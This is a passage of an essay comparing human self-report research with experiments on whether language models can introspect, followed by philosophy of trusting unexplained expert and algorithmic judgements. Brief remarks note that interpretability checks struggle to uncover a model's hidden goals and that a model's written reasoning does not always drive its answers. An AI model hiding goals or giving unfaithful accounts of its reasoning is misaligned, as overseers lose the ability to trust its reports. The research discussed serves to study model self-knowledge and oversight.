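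| Correlation of reported with inferred weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same models after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights are random, the models can't guess them from common sense. Common sense suggests that buyers like high ceilings, for example, but half of these characters should dislike them. The original models could rely only on common sense, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights. To train the models in self-report, the researchers gave them the correct weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, so they couldn't have memorised the answers.

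This training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the models could have used common sense to produce both the choices and the reports.

A correlation of 0.75 also doesn't prove that the models could report how strong each preference was. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that always answered 100 or −100, with the correct sign, would achieve a correlation of about 0.87. The reports are clearly better than guesses, but the models may have got most of the directions right and few of the strengths.

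Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models' reports depend on whatever drives their choices. Training on the choices might have taught the models to choose in a certain way and, as a separate side effect, to describe themselves in a matching way.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* by repeating the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, and saving copies during training. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. In an early copy, the weights inferred from its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the inferred weights. In a later copy the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

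The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each for a single new character. In each pair, one add-on was attached to the early copy and reported badly, and the other was attached to the later copy and reported well. For every add-on, they measured how much each part contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the add-ons that reported well and 0.08 in those that reported badly, where 1 means identical patterns. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the add-on on the other. The add-ons that reported well needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of their behaviour than those that reported badly.

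This is fairly good evidence that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The later copy also depended on earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. In a smaller model, restricting the training to the early layers did make the reports more accurate.

The similarity scores overlap too much to tell whether any one model's report is grounded. Some models that reported accurately scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest they may be "correct confabulators", whose descriptions are right but don't come from what drives the choices. Nisbett and Wilson claimed that all of people's correct reports are of this kind, but they had no way to look inside a person and check.

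### Injecting a concept

The experiments on preferences concern a lasting disposition, whereas Lindsey tested whether a model can detect something happening inside it at the time. To find a direction in the model's activity that represents bread, for example, he recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the direction to its activity while it answered.

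He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the concept's name, and identified the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported an injected thought. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the effect.

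Most of the failures were plain denials. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the concept. The successful responses also contained details he could not check, such as descriptions of how the thought felt.

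The successes meet the first three criteria because they were accurate, they depended on the injection, and the model reported the injection before writing anything that could reveal the concept. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth. The model was asked whether it detected a thought, so an urge to write "bread" would not be enough to make it answer yes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation, that the models detect something odd without detecting that anyone has changed their activity. In Lindsey's trials, the oddness and the change always occurred together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its activity. Because the Claude models' weights are secret, they tested open models instead.

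Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only options were an injection or nothing. But they also often reported an injection when they had instead been manipulated through the prompt. When prompt manipulation was added as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This undermines the claim that these two models can recognise an injection as such. The implication for Claude is less clear, because Claude also had to identify the concept. A mixture of processes could still explain its successes if oddness produced the yes and the injected direction then made the word "bread" likely. Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed their test might not represent its own states. For example, a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a limit, and its report would be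 accurate, grounded and internal.

Singh and colleagues also reviewed experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well, so the models could have made their predictions without any private information. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against this problem, but note that the models in that study may have reported stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their own activity as it happened.

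Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a harder task with this criticism in mind. They showed three small open models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label or answer "none", and only its first word counted. On average, the models found the right position in 44 to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89% of trials. The researchers picked the concepts that the models located best, so the rates for ordinary concepts are lower.

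Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. The researchers found 32 heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer that help to select which position. To separate the two roles, they combined the middle heads' activity from a run with an injection at one position with the later heads' activity from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the later heads' run in about 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the middle heads' run in 3 to 5%.

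A vague sense that something is odd would not reveal where the injection was, but a circuit that compares ten positions and picks the odd one could, without representing anything as a state of the model itself. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean, because Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that monitors the first, and nobody has yet found one.

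### Which internal states reach the answer

A model may also hold information about an injection that does not appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether there had been an injection. The probability of a yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the answers alone would suggest that the model had not detected the injection.

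The researchers then gave the model a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of a "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. They also checked how likely each answer was at each layer. After an injection, "yes" became very likely late in the network, but the last two or three layers greatly reduced its probability.

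Some of this may reflect general uncertainty. Injections also changed the model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers changed more than the answers about injection did. But the model could sometimes pick the right concept from a list of nine, which uncertainty alone would not explain. With the best of 24 prompts, it identified programming almost every time and death 89% of the time, though it never identified cats or bread.

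The document that helped one model reduced the accuracy of another, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75% to 38%. So asking in only one way can't establish what a model can report. Ericsson and Simon reached a similar conclusion about people.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues argued that the representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which many mental processes share whatever information enters the workspace. If they are right, a model could report some of its states well but be unable to report others.

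Researchers at Anthropic have also tried to turn a model's internal activity into English without relying on the model's own reports. Šekrst and Geld describe their method, which is called a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model converts a pattern of activity into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. For three Claude models, the rebuilt patterns captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

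Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. They imagine the description "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". If the first half is enough to rebuild the pattern, the second half could be false without reducing the score much, and a reader would have no way to tell.

Anthropic's researchers did check some descriptions in other ways. According to one description, the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed this word to "mouse", rebuilt the pattern of activity from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Such a check is possible when a plan leads to visible behaviour. Šekrst and Geld point out that it is much harder for hidden goals, which the method's developers most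 want to find.

### The same experiments on people and models

Several experiments on people have close counterparts for language models, and each counterpart allows a check that the original did not:

| Experiment on people | Counterpart for models | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Do shoppers mention a stocking's position? | Does the reasoning mention a planted hint? | Ask the same model again without the hint |
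| Do reported weights match choices between homes? | Do reported weights match choices after training on random ones? | Set the preferences in advance |
| Do people explain a choice they did not make? | Does a model accept a word that someone else put in its answer? | Insert the missing intention |
| Does thinking aloud reveal a person's reasoning? | Does written reasoning reveal a model's? | Change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |

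The check in the first row addresses Smith and Miller's objection that nobody can observe what a shopper would have chosen from a different arrangement. Researchers can ask a model the same question twice, with identical settings and no memory of the first time, and change only the hint.

The third row comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether the model had meant it. Claude normally called the word an accident, whereas most people in the choice-blindness studies accepted the swapped photograph. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as its own. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. People's reports may combine sources in a similar way. A 2021 choice-blindness study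 cited by Šekrst and Geld, which used a brain-computer interface, found that people relied on both internal evidence about their decision and outside feedback, and that misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

Similar scores can still come from different processes. Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models reported decision weights about as accurately as the people Morris and colleagues studied. But those people had just made a hundred choices and could remember them. The models answered in a new conversation with no record of any choice, so they could only have drawn on what training had stored in their parameters. A closer human equivalent would be someone who still knows what she likes but has lost all memory of her past decisions.

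Šekrst and Geld cite a review of 94 studies that found simply thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how accurately people performed a task. By contrast, a language model's written reasoning becomes part of the input for its next words, and models that write out their steps answer more questions correctly. The text can therefore help produce the answer as well as report how the model reached it, although the experiments with shortened and altered reasoning show that the answer doesn't always depend on the text.

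The foundation could run the simplest of these checks itself by giving a language model the same proposal under two sets of names. The model would not recognise the proposal the second time, whereas the grant-maker might. If the rating changed and the explanation didn't mention the team, the explanation would have left out something that affected the rating.

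## Whether to rely on a judgement that cannot be explained

The foundation has to decide whether to act on the grant-maker's ratings even if she can't say why she rates one team above another. Philosophers have a stock example of such an expert, a woman who sexes day-old chicks. She is nearly always right, but can only say that she just sees the difference. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's version, she is actually smelling it. Real sexers also claim that they just see it, and Horsey compares their claims with those of chess masters, wine tasters and doctors making a diagnosis. But real sexers rely on a shape that two psychologists managed to draw, so the philosophers' sexer is partly fictional. She is still a useful example because she is accurate but can't explain her judgements.

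### Justified without reasons

Suppose she picks up a chick and believes that it is male. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether this belief is justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, internalists think that justification depends only on factors internal to a person, and externalists deny this. "Internal" most often means accessible by reflection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains. On that reading, internalists can argue as follows:

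1. A belief is justified only if its holder can find out, by reflecting, what supports it.
2. When the sexer reflects, she finds only that the chick strikes her as male. She finds nothing that connects this impression with the chick's sex.
3. So her belief is not justified, however often she is right.

Reliabilists, the best-known externalists, reject the first premise. They hold that a belief is justified if the process that formed it is reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs. One advantage of this view, according to Beddor, is that it explains how justification is connected to truth. On this view, small children can also have justified beliefs about what is in front of them, even though they can't give grounds for those beliefs.

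Internalists answer with cases of unfamiliar faculties. In one by Laurence BonJour, a man called Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people feel that Norman should not trust this belief. Egeland (2020) defends the internalist explanation that a belief is justified only if the person who holds it can tell, at least in principle, what supports it.

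Unlike Norman, a working chick sexer has a track record. An expert checked her judgements during training, so she can reason that chicks which strike her as male have nearly always turned out to be male. She can reach this conclusion by reflection, and an internalist can accept it as a justification for her judgement even though it doesn't explain how she makes it. Internalists and externalists disagree only about a reliable sexer whom nobody has ever checked.

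Reflection is little help to a trainee deciding whether to rely on her own judgement. Two trainees could be equally confident even though one judges 98% of chicks correctly and the other half. Kahneman and Klein warn that a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same, and this applies to both trainees. In *Access Externalism*, Gibbons (2006) argues for externalism using pairs of people who are alike inside and cannot tell their situations apart by introspection, although only one of them seems to be justified. But even if the better trainee's belief is justified, she cannot know that she is the better one until somebody checks their answers.

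Reliabilists face the generality problem. A process is reliable or unreliable only over some class of cases, and each belief belongs to many classes. Professional sexers are almost always right about live chicks, but they did much worse on Biederman and Shiffrar's pictures of rare types. If a sexer is holding a live chick of a rare type, it isn't obvious which record applies. Brandom concludes that accounts of knowledge based on objective probabilities can't give a stable answer to whether a belief counts as knowledge. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that the problem does not undermine an account that uses conditional probabilities, such as how likely a sexer would be to call the chick male if it were in fact female. Anyone who cites a track record faces a practical version of the same problem, because the record may come from easier cases than the one at hand.

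### What a listener needs

A farmer who hires a chick sexer needs evidence that she is reliable. He can get it by having her sort 20 chicks and then raising them to see whether she was right. Someone who guessed would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If she gets them all right, he has an excellent reason to believe her about the next chick of the same breed, and an explanation of her method would add little to it. Without such a check, he would not have that reason, even if she were superb.

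Few listeners can test every expert they consult this way. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that novices can decide which experts to trust by looking at track records, what other experts think and the strength of the arguments. But judging each of these takes background knowledge that a novice may not have.

Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, show that a community can learn whom to trust without anyone explaining or evaluating anything. They took data from 376 Americans who had each judged how likely it was that 1,200 general-knowledge claims were true, and turned each person into an agent in a simulation. Every agent started with an urn containing one ticket for each agent, including itself. The simulation then repeated these steps for up to 1,000 rounds:

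1. Each agent picks a claim at random and draws a ticket to choose an informant.
2. The simulation reveals whether the claim is true, and compares the agent's own probability with the informant's.
3. If the informant's was closer to the truth, the agent adds another ticket with the informant's name. Otherwise it adds one with its own.

Agents consulted the most accurate people more often over time, although no agent kept a score or asked for a reason. They learned faster when they pooled their tickets, which works like a shared reputation. Douven and Kriegeskorte describe how trust can arise this way, but do not present this as proof that the trust is justified.

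The argument depends mostly on the second step, in which the right answer becomes known after every consultation, as it does for the farmer when the chicks grow up. A community that never learned the answers, or learned them decades later, would have no way to reinforce good judgement. It might reward confidence or popularity instead, without being able to tell.

### Kulveit's case against demanding reasons

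Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that demanding reasons can do harm. He was responding to calls for more legibility, which is the degree to which others can follow and check the reasoning behind a claim. His main analogy is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo chose its moves with two tools:

- A tree search worked through possible continuations. People can read any of these as a sequence of board positions.
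- A neural network judged how promising each position was. It had learned this from a huge number of games, and nobody could trace a verdict back to particular ones.

A justification of one of AlphaGo's moves could include part of its search but not the network's evaluation, which Kulveit considers the most important part. He thinks mastery of a field often means having a well-trained network of this kind in one's head.

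He also suggests that the mind has one process for reaching conclusions and another for justifying them, which is what the choice-blindness experiments would suggest. A person may reach a conclusion by intuition and think of a respectable argument for it afterwards. If a friend refutes the argument, the person still believes the conclusion, because she never relied on the argument. Engineers could make AlphaGo do something similar by having it search for a few continuations that match its network's evaluation. A viewer might find them convincing and still have only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position highly.

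Kulveit expects three harms from a strong norm of legibility:

1. People come under more pressure to invent arguments that hide the real source of their conclusions.
2. They judge worse. A Go master who had to play whichever move he could best justify would become a much weaker player.
3. They give up good judgements for bad reasons. Someone offers a weak argument for a sound intuition, loses the argument and then drops the intuition.

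The first and third harms are plausible given how easily people produce reasons for choices they never made, but Kulveit doesn't measure how often either happens. The evidence for the second is mixed. Dermatologists diagnosed less accurately when they read a full list of features first, but most of Goldberg's formulas, which kept only the part of a clinician's judgement that a weighted sum can express, predicted better than the clinicians they copied. Whether an expert does worse by relying only on what she can justify depends on how much of the rest of her judgement is knowledge and how much is noise.

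Kulveit adds in a footnote that the policy network of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, doesn't use tree search when playing. This is true only of the network by itself, because AlphaZero combines it with a tree search. In chess it searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for the conventional program it beat, according to DeepMind's 2018 paper. In 2017 DeepMind tested the network of AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate program, without search. The network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost, so the network would practically never beat the full program. This suggests that a good intuition gains a lot from explicit checking, though it doesn't refute the analogy, since the search itself depends on the network.

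Kulveit thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and he recommends moving legibility up a level. A person may rely on an intuition she can't explain, but she should say what she trained it on, for example by mentioning that she has played Go at national level. The grant-maker could tell the foundation that she has read two thousand proposals and followed eighty of the funded projects to the end, but has never learned what became of the ones she rejected. This wouldn't explain any of her ratings, but the foundation could use it to judge roughly how well her experience meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, and would have reason to be careful about her rejections.

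She may not be able to say much more about where the intuition came from. Ben Pace, who discussed an earlier version of the argument with Kulveit, compares an intuition to a summary statistic that someone keeps after throwing away the data. He gives the example of two people who disagree deeply about how society should work. One has repeatedly seen trust in others go wrong, while the other has seen it go well. They learned in the same way, but each now has only a feeling, without the cases that produced it. If they could describe the kinds of group they had lived in, they might at least see why they disagree.

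### What readers said in reply

One reader of the essay agreed with most of it but had seen people use it unfairly. When someone complains that their reasoning is hard to follow, they cite their intuition and track record. When someone points out that the track record is poor, they say that past mistakes don't make them wrong now and that critics should engage with the argument. Either defence is reasonable by itself, but people who can always switch between them can deflect any criticism. They could avoid this by saying beforehand which one others should judge them by. The same reader thought the right amount of legibility depends on the audience. She relies on it heavily when writing for strangers, but with close friends she will say something she can't justify and work it out with them over months.

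Another reader objected to Kulveit's use of the Go analogy for AI safety, where he thinks some of the main disagreements lie beyond the current limits of legible reasoning. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have thought about the subject for over a decade and still disagree, largely, he says, because of "taste". A newcomer who listens to them is like a novice watching two Go masters disagree about a position, except that she can't ask them to play it out, because both are on the same side. The reader replied that Go masters have won many games. A novice can therefore see from their record that they are experts, and playing those games gave them the feedback they needed to become experts. Nobody has had comparable feedback on whether advanced AI will be catastrophic, so arguments that others can check and predictions that can fail are among the few tools available.

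Kulveit answered that people can look at past research and at who was early to make good, non-obvious arguments. He thinks this is about as easy to check as skill in advanced mathematics or philosophy. But a record of good arguments shows that someone is good at arguing, and is weaker evidence that her hunches are right when she can't argue for them, which is when a listener would have to rely on them. Other people could also judge her arguments to be good only because she had put them in a form they could follow. The objection seems right for this case. Kulveit's advice works best in fields where experts regularly find out whether they were right, which are also the fields where listeners least need an explanation.

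A third reader suggested that people could compare intuitions without explaining them by saying what they expect to happen. In one of the essay's examples, someone feels that another person shouldn't take up Getting Things Done, a system for managing tasks. This reader would have her imagine him trying it and describe what she expects to see. She might expect him to become more anxious, or to stop after two weeks. If he tries it anyway, both of them will soon know whether she was right. The foundation could do this too. The grant-maker may not be able to say why a team worries her, but she can probably say whether she expects the team to miss its deadlines, fall out or produce a dull result, and she would get some feedback on any of these predictions within a year or two.

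### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Suppose a baker applies for a loan to buy a new oven, and the bank refuses. A loan officer may have made the decision, or a neural network. Many people would insist on an explanation more strongly if it was the network. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that this is a double standard, and that people hold it because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

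1. Human decision-makers give reasons, but they do not reveal the mental processes that led to the decision, and often they are wrong about them.
2. We usually accept such reasons as sufficient.
3. How much transparency we require should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
4. So we should accept similar reasons from machines, and not insist on an account of their inner workings.

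One researcher, quoted in support of the first premise, says that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, based on how much they like the applicant, and that a well-groomed young person does better than an unshaven one. Courts are another example. Judges must give reasons, but appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent.

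Zerilli and colleagues mainly criticise a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee would bar any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. In fields such as medicine and finance, it would let regulators insist on more transparent systems even if these were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that human doctors and bankers don't meet this standard of explanation, and that imposing it on machines could keep better systems out of the fields that need them most. They support a right to an explanation, because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. But they think machines should explain decisions as people do, by giving reasons such as "she stayed at home because she is saving for a house", since a description of billions of neurons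 would not help anyone understand that decision.

The bank might explain to the baker that her existing debts counted strongly against her, that her twelve years in business counted slightly in her favour, and that it would have approved the loan if she had owed €5,000 less. Zerilli and colleagues take these forms of explanation from work by Reuben Binns and colleagues on how fair people find automated decisions. In one example from that work, a car insurer tells a driver that he would have got the cheapest price if he had driven less at night. With such an explanation, the baker can correct the bank if it has her debts wrong, or pay some off and apply again.

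Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a higher standard is right for machines in two kinds of situation. In the first, people need to know how the system works, because its design explains what went wrong. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed with 189 people on board. An automatic system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle. Explained in terms of reasons, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly, but that explanation omits the fact an engineer needs, which is that the system relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have more responsibility for what a machine does, because they can inspect and change its design, whereas they can't redesign a pilot's brain.

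In the second situation, a network has no reasons that anyone could state. It might classify a photograph using a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by two more terms. No ordinary belief corresponds to such a quantity. A second program could produce a readable approximation, but people might be unable to check whether it matched what the network did. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that the only explanation left is a description of the network's design.

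Suppose the bank's software misread the baker's annual income as her monthly income, making her yearly total twelve times too high and her tax payments suspiciously low. The statement "your tax payments did not match your income" would accurately describe the basis for the decision, but someone would have to examine the software to find the error. This supports the first argument, although a loan officer could misread the form too, and the bank would then examine the form. The second argument helps her less. If the network's output depended on a combination of a hundred figures that has no name, a description of its layers and weights would give her nothing to correct. That would be a reason for the bank to use a different system, but the description would not replace an explanation.

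Zerilli and colleagues accept one justification for a double standard. If machines could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, it would make sense to require them to be. They say that nobody has argued that machines could also be more transparent. But machines can already be more transparent in one respect. The bank can lower the baker's debts in its records, run the network again and see whether the decision changes, whereas it can only ask a loan officer what she would have done. When a bank can test its explanations this easily, it seems reasonable to require it to do so, even though nobody could require this of a person.

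### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that human explanations have a further advantage, even when they are false, because people who give a reason commit themselves to it. If a loan officer tells the baker that the baker's income is too irregular, and then approves a musician whose income is just as irregular, colleagues will accuse the officer of inconsistency. To avoid this, the officer starts to apply the reason she gave, so it becomes a better guide to her later decisions than it was to the first. An explanation program that only describes a network doesn't change the network in this way, so a wrong explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices.

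Some evidence suggests that giving reasons for a view can lead people to adopt it. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had explained why they chose a face they had rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, people accepted false feedback about their political opinions, and the resulting change in their opinions was still measurable a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the opinion they hadn't originally held.

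This is a real difference, but it helps the next applicant more than the baker. Even if the officer adopts a false reason afterwards, it still isn't why she refused this loan. Committing to a reason also makes a judge more consistent without making her more accurate. If irregular income is a poor sign of whether people repay, the officer will now make the same mistake more consistently.

### Consideration for the person refused

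Another argument for explanations does not depend on accuracy. A decision that could change someone's life should take her circumstances into account, and she is owed some sign that it did. On this view, a bank could wrong the baker by refusing her a loan without considering her case, even if refusing was correct. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) quotes Scott Robbins, who uses a refused loan to illustrate a related point. He argues that because a refusal can cause an applicant and her partner serious distress, the bank must make sure that the refusal was not based on inappropriate considerations.

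An officer who refuses the baker within seconds because of her clothes has not given her due consideration either. The argument therefore justifies a higher standard for machines only if people usually do consider each case and machines do not. A letter full of reasons is also poor evidence that anyone considered her case. Zerilli and colleagues mention an experiment by Ellen Langer in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave a reason, even if it was only that she had to make copies. It would be better evidence if the baker could submit a fact that the form did not ask for, such as a signed contract to supply a hotel, and that fact could change the result. A network that accepts only forty fixed figures can't take such a fact into account, however well its decisions are explained, but the bank could still have an officer read what she sends.

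### Which people to compare machines with

The answer also depends on whom we compare the machine with. Ross thinks we should compare opaque AI with experts, rather than with ordinary people making ordinary decisions, as is usually done. A patient cannot follow her doctor's full reasoning without much of the same training, yet it is sensible and ethical for her to rely on it, even when her life is at stake. She trusts the doctor because institutions test doctors, license them and can take the licence away. Ross argues that transparency is mainly a proxy for trustworthiness, so we could do without it if we could establish trustworthiness another way.

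This is more restrictive than it sounds. Ross adapts conditions that the philosopher John Hardwig set out for relying on experts, and would consider an opaque system for an important task only if

- neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale,
- transparent systems could not do it as well, and
- nobody could explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available.

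The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task. The baker's bank would probably fail the second condition. Banks can use simple formulas to judge loans. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross cites, wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across an important decision that required a black box. Ross acknowledges that her conditions would rule out many existing uses of opaque AI.

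A patient can't follow her doctor's reasoning, but other doctors mostly can, which is how a licensing board finds out that a doctor is incompetent. There may be nobody who understands an opaque network in this way, which weakens the comparison with experts. Ross proposes that developers build several systems with different designs and data and see whether they agree. This would help if the data don't share the same faults, but systems can agree and still be wrong, as the experts who overrated long ears of corn did. She also suggests, more tentatively, that the number of training rounds a network has completed could stand in for the years over which an expert proves herself. It is hard to see how, because each round reuses the same examples, so a thousand rounds on one set of loans don't show that the network can judge new loans.

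### What an explanation is for

An explanation can serve several purposes, though people on both sides of this debate often talk as if it had only one. The baker, the bank, a regulator and a trainee may all ask why the bank refused the loan, but they would use the answer differently, and a good track record can replace an explanation for only some of those uses.

A track record works best for checking accuracy. To find out how often its decisions are right, the bank should count its successes and failures, because a bad decision can still have a plausible explanation. Zerilli and colleagues call this performance-based auditing and recommend it where the stakes are high. For less important uses they would accept accreditation, which checks only whether the person or system has the right qualifications. But the bank knows only whether the people it lent to paid it back, not whether those it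 refused would have done so. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them anyway, chosen at random. A record also can't show whether the future will resemble the past. If the bank knows that its system relies on how regularly customers pay in cash, it can guess that the system will misjudge bakers once their customers all pay by card. From the record alone, the bank would discover this only after the mistakes had happened.

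**Contesting a decision.** The baker wants to know whether the bank is wrong about her, and a good overall record is little help. For example, a system might assess 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would not. If it refuses 80 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, it is right about 93.5% of applicants, but 45 of its 125 refusals, or 36%, are wrong. Even if that figure were much lower, she would need to know which facts counted against her before she could show that one of them was false. She can learn this without understanding the whole network if the bank gives her a short statement, which it has tested, of what would have changed the decision. If the bank can't provide one, the next best option is a fresh decision by someone who has not seen the first.

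**Assigning responsibility.** If the refusal was a mistake, someone may owe the baker an apology or compensation. A rule that the bank must pay for wrongful refusals, whether a person or a machine made them, would not require an explanation of the decision, but deciding whether anyone is to blame does. Investigators could not have learned from years of safe flights who chose to rely on one sensor in the 737 Max, or whether that person had reason to know better. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a machine does not need the threat of punishment to behave well, because it has no motives that could lead it astray. But the people who build, sell and use it do, and a regulator who can't find out why a system failed will have trouble telling carelessness from bad luck.

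A trainee can use a track record to decide whom to learn from, but not to work out what to learn. He can sometimes work that out without an explanation. One reader of Kulveit's essay described how he studies chess puzzles. When he doesn't understand a solution, he plays his own move against a chess program and watches what happens. He sees only that he loses when he plays that way, and has to work out the general lesson himself. He concluded that such a program is a useful tool for teaching but not a good teacher. His method also works only because the program can play out any alternative within minutes. The grant-maker's trainee can't fund a rejected proposal to see what happens, so he needs an explanation more than the chess player does, and he has fewer ways to find out whether the reasons she gives are the right ones.
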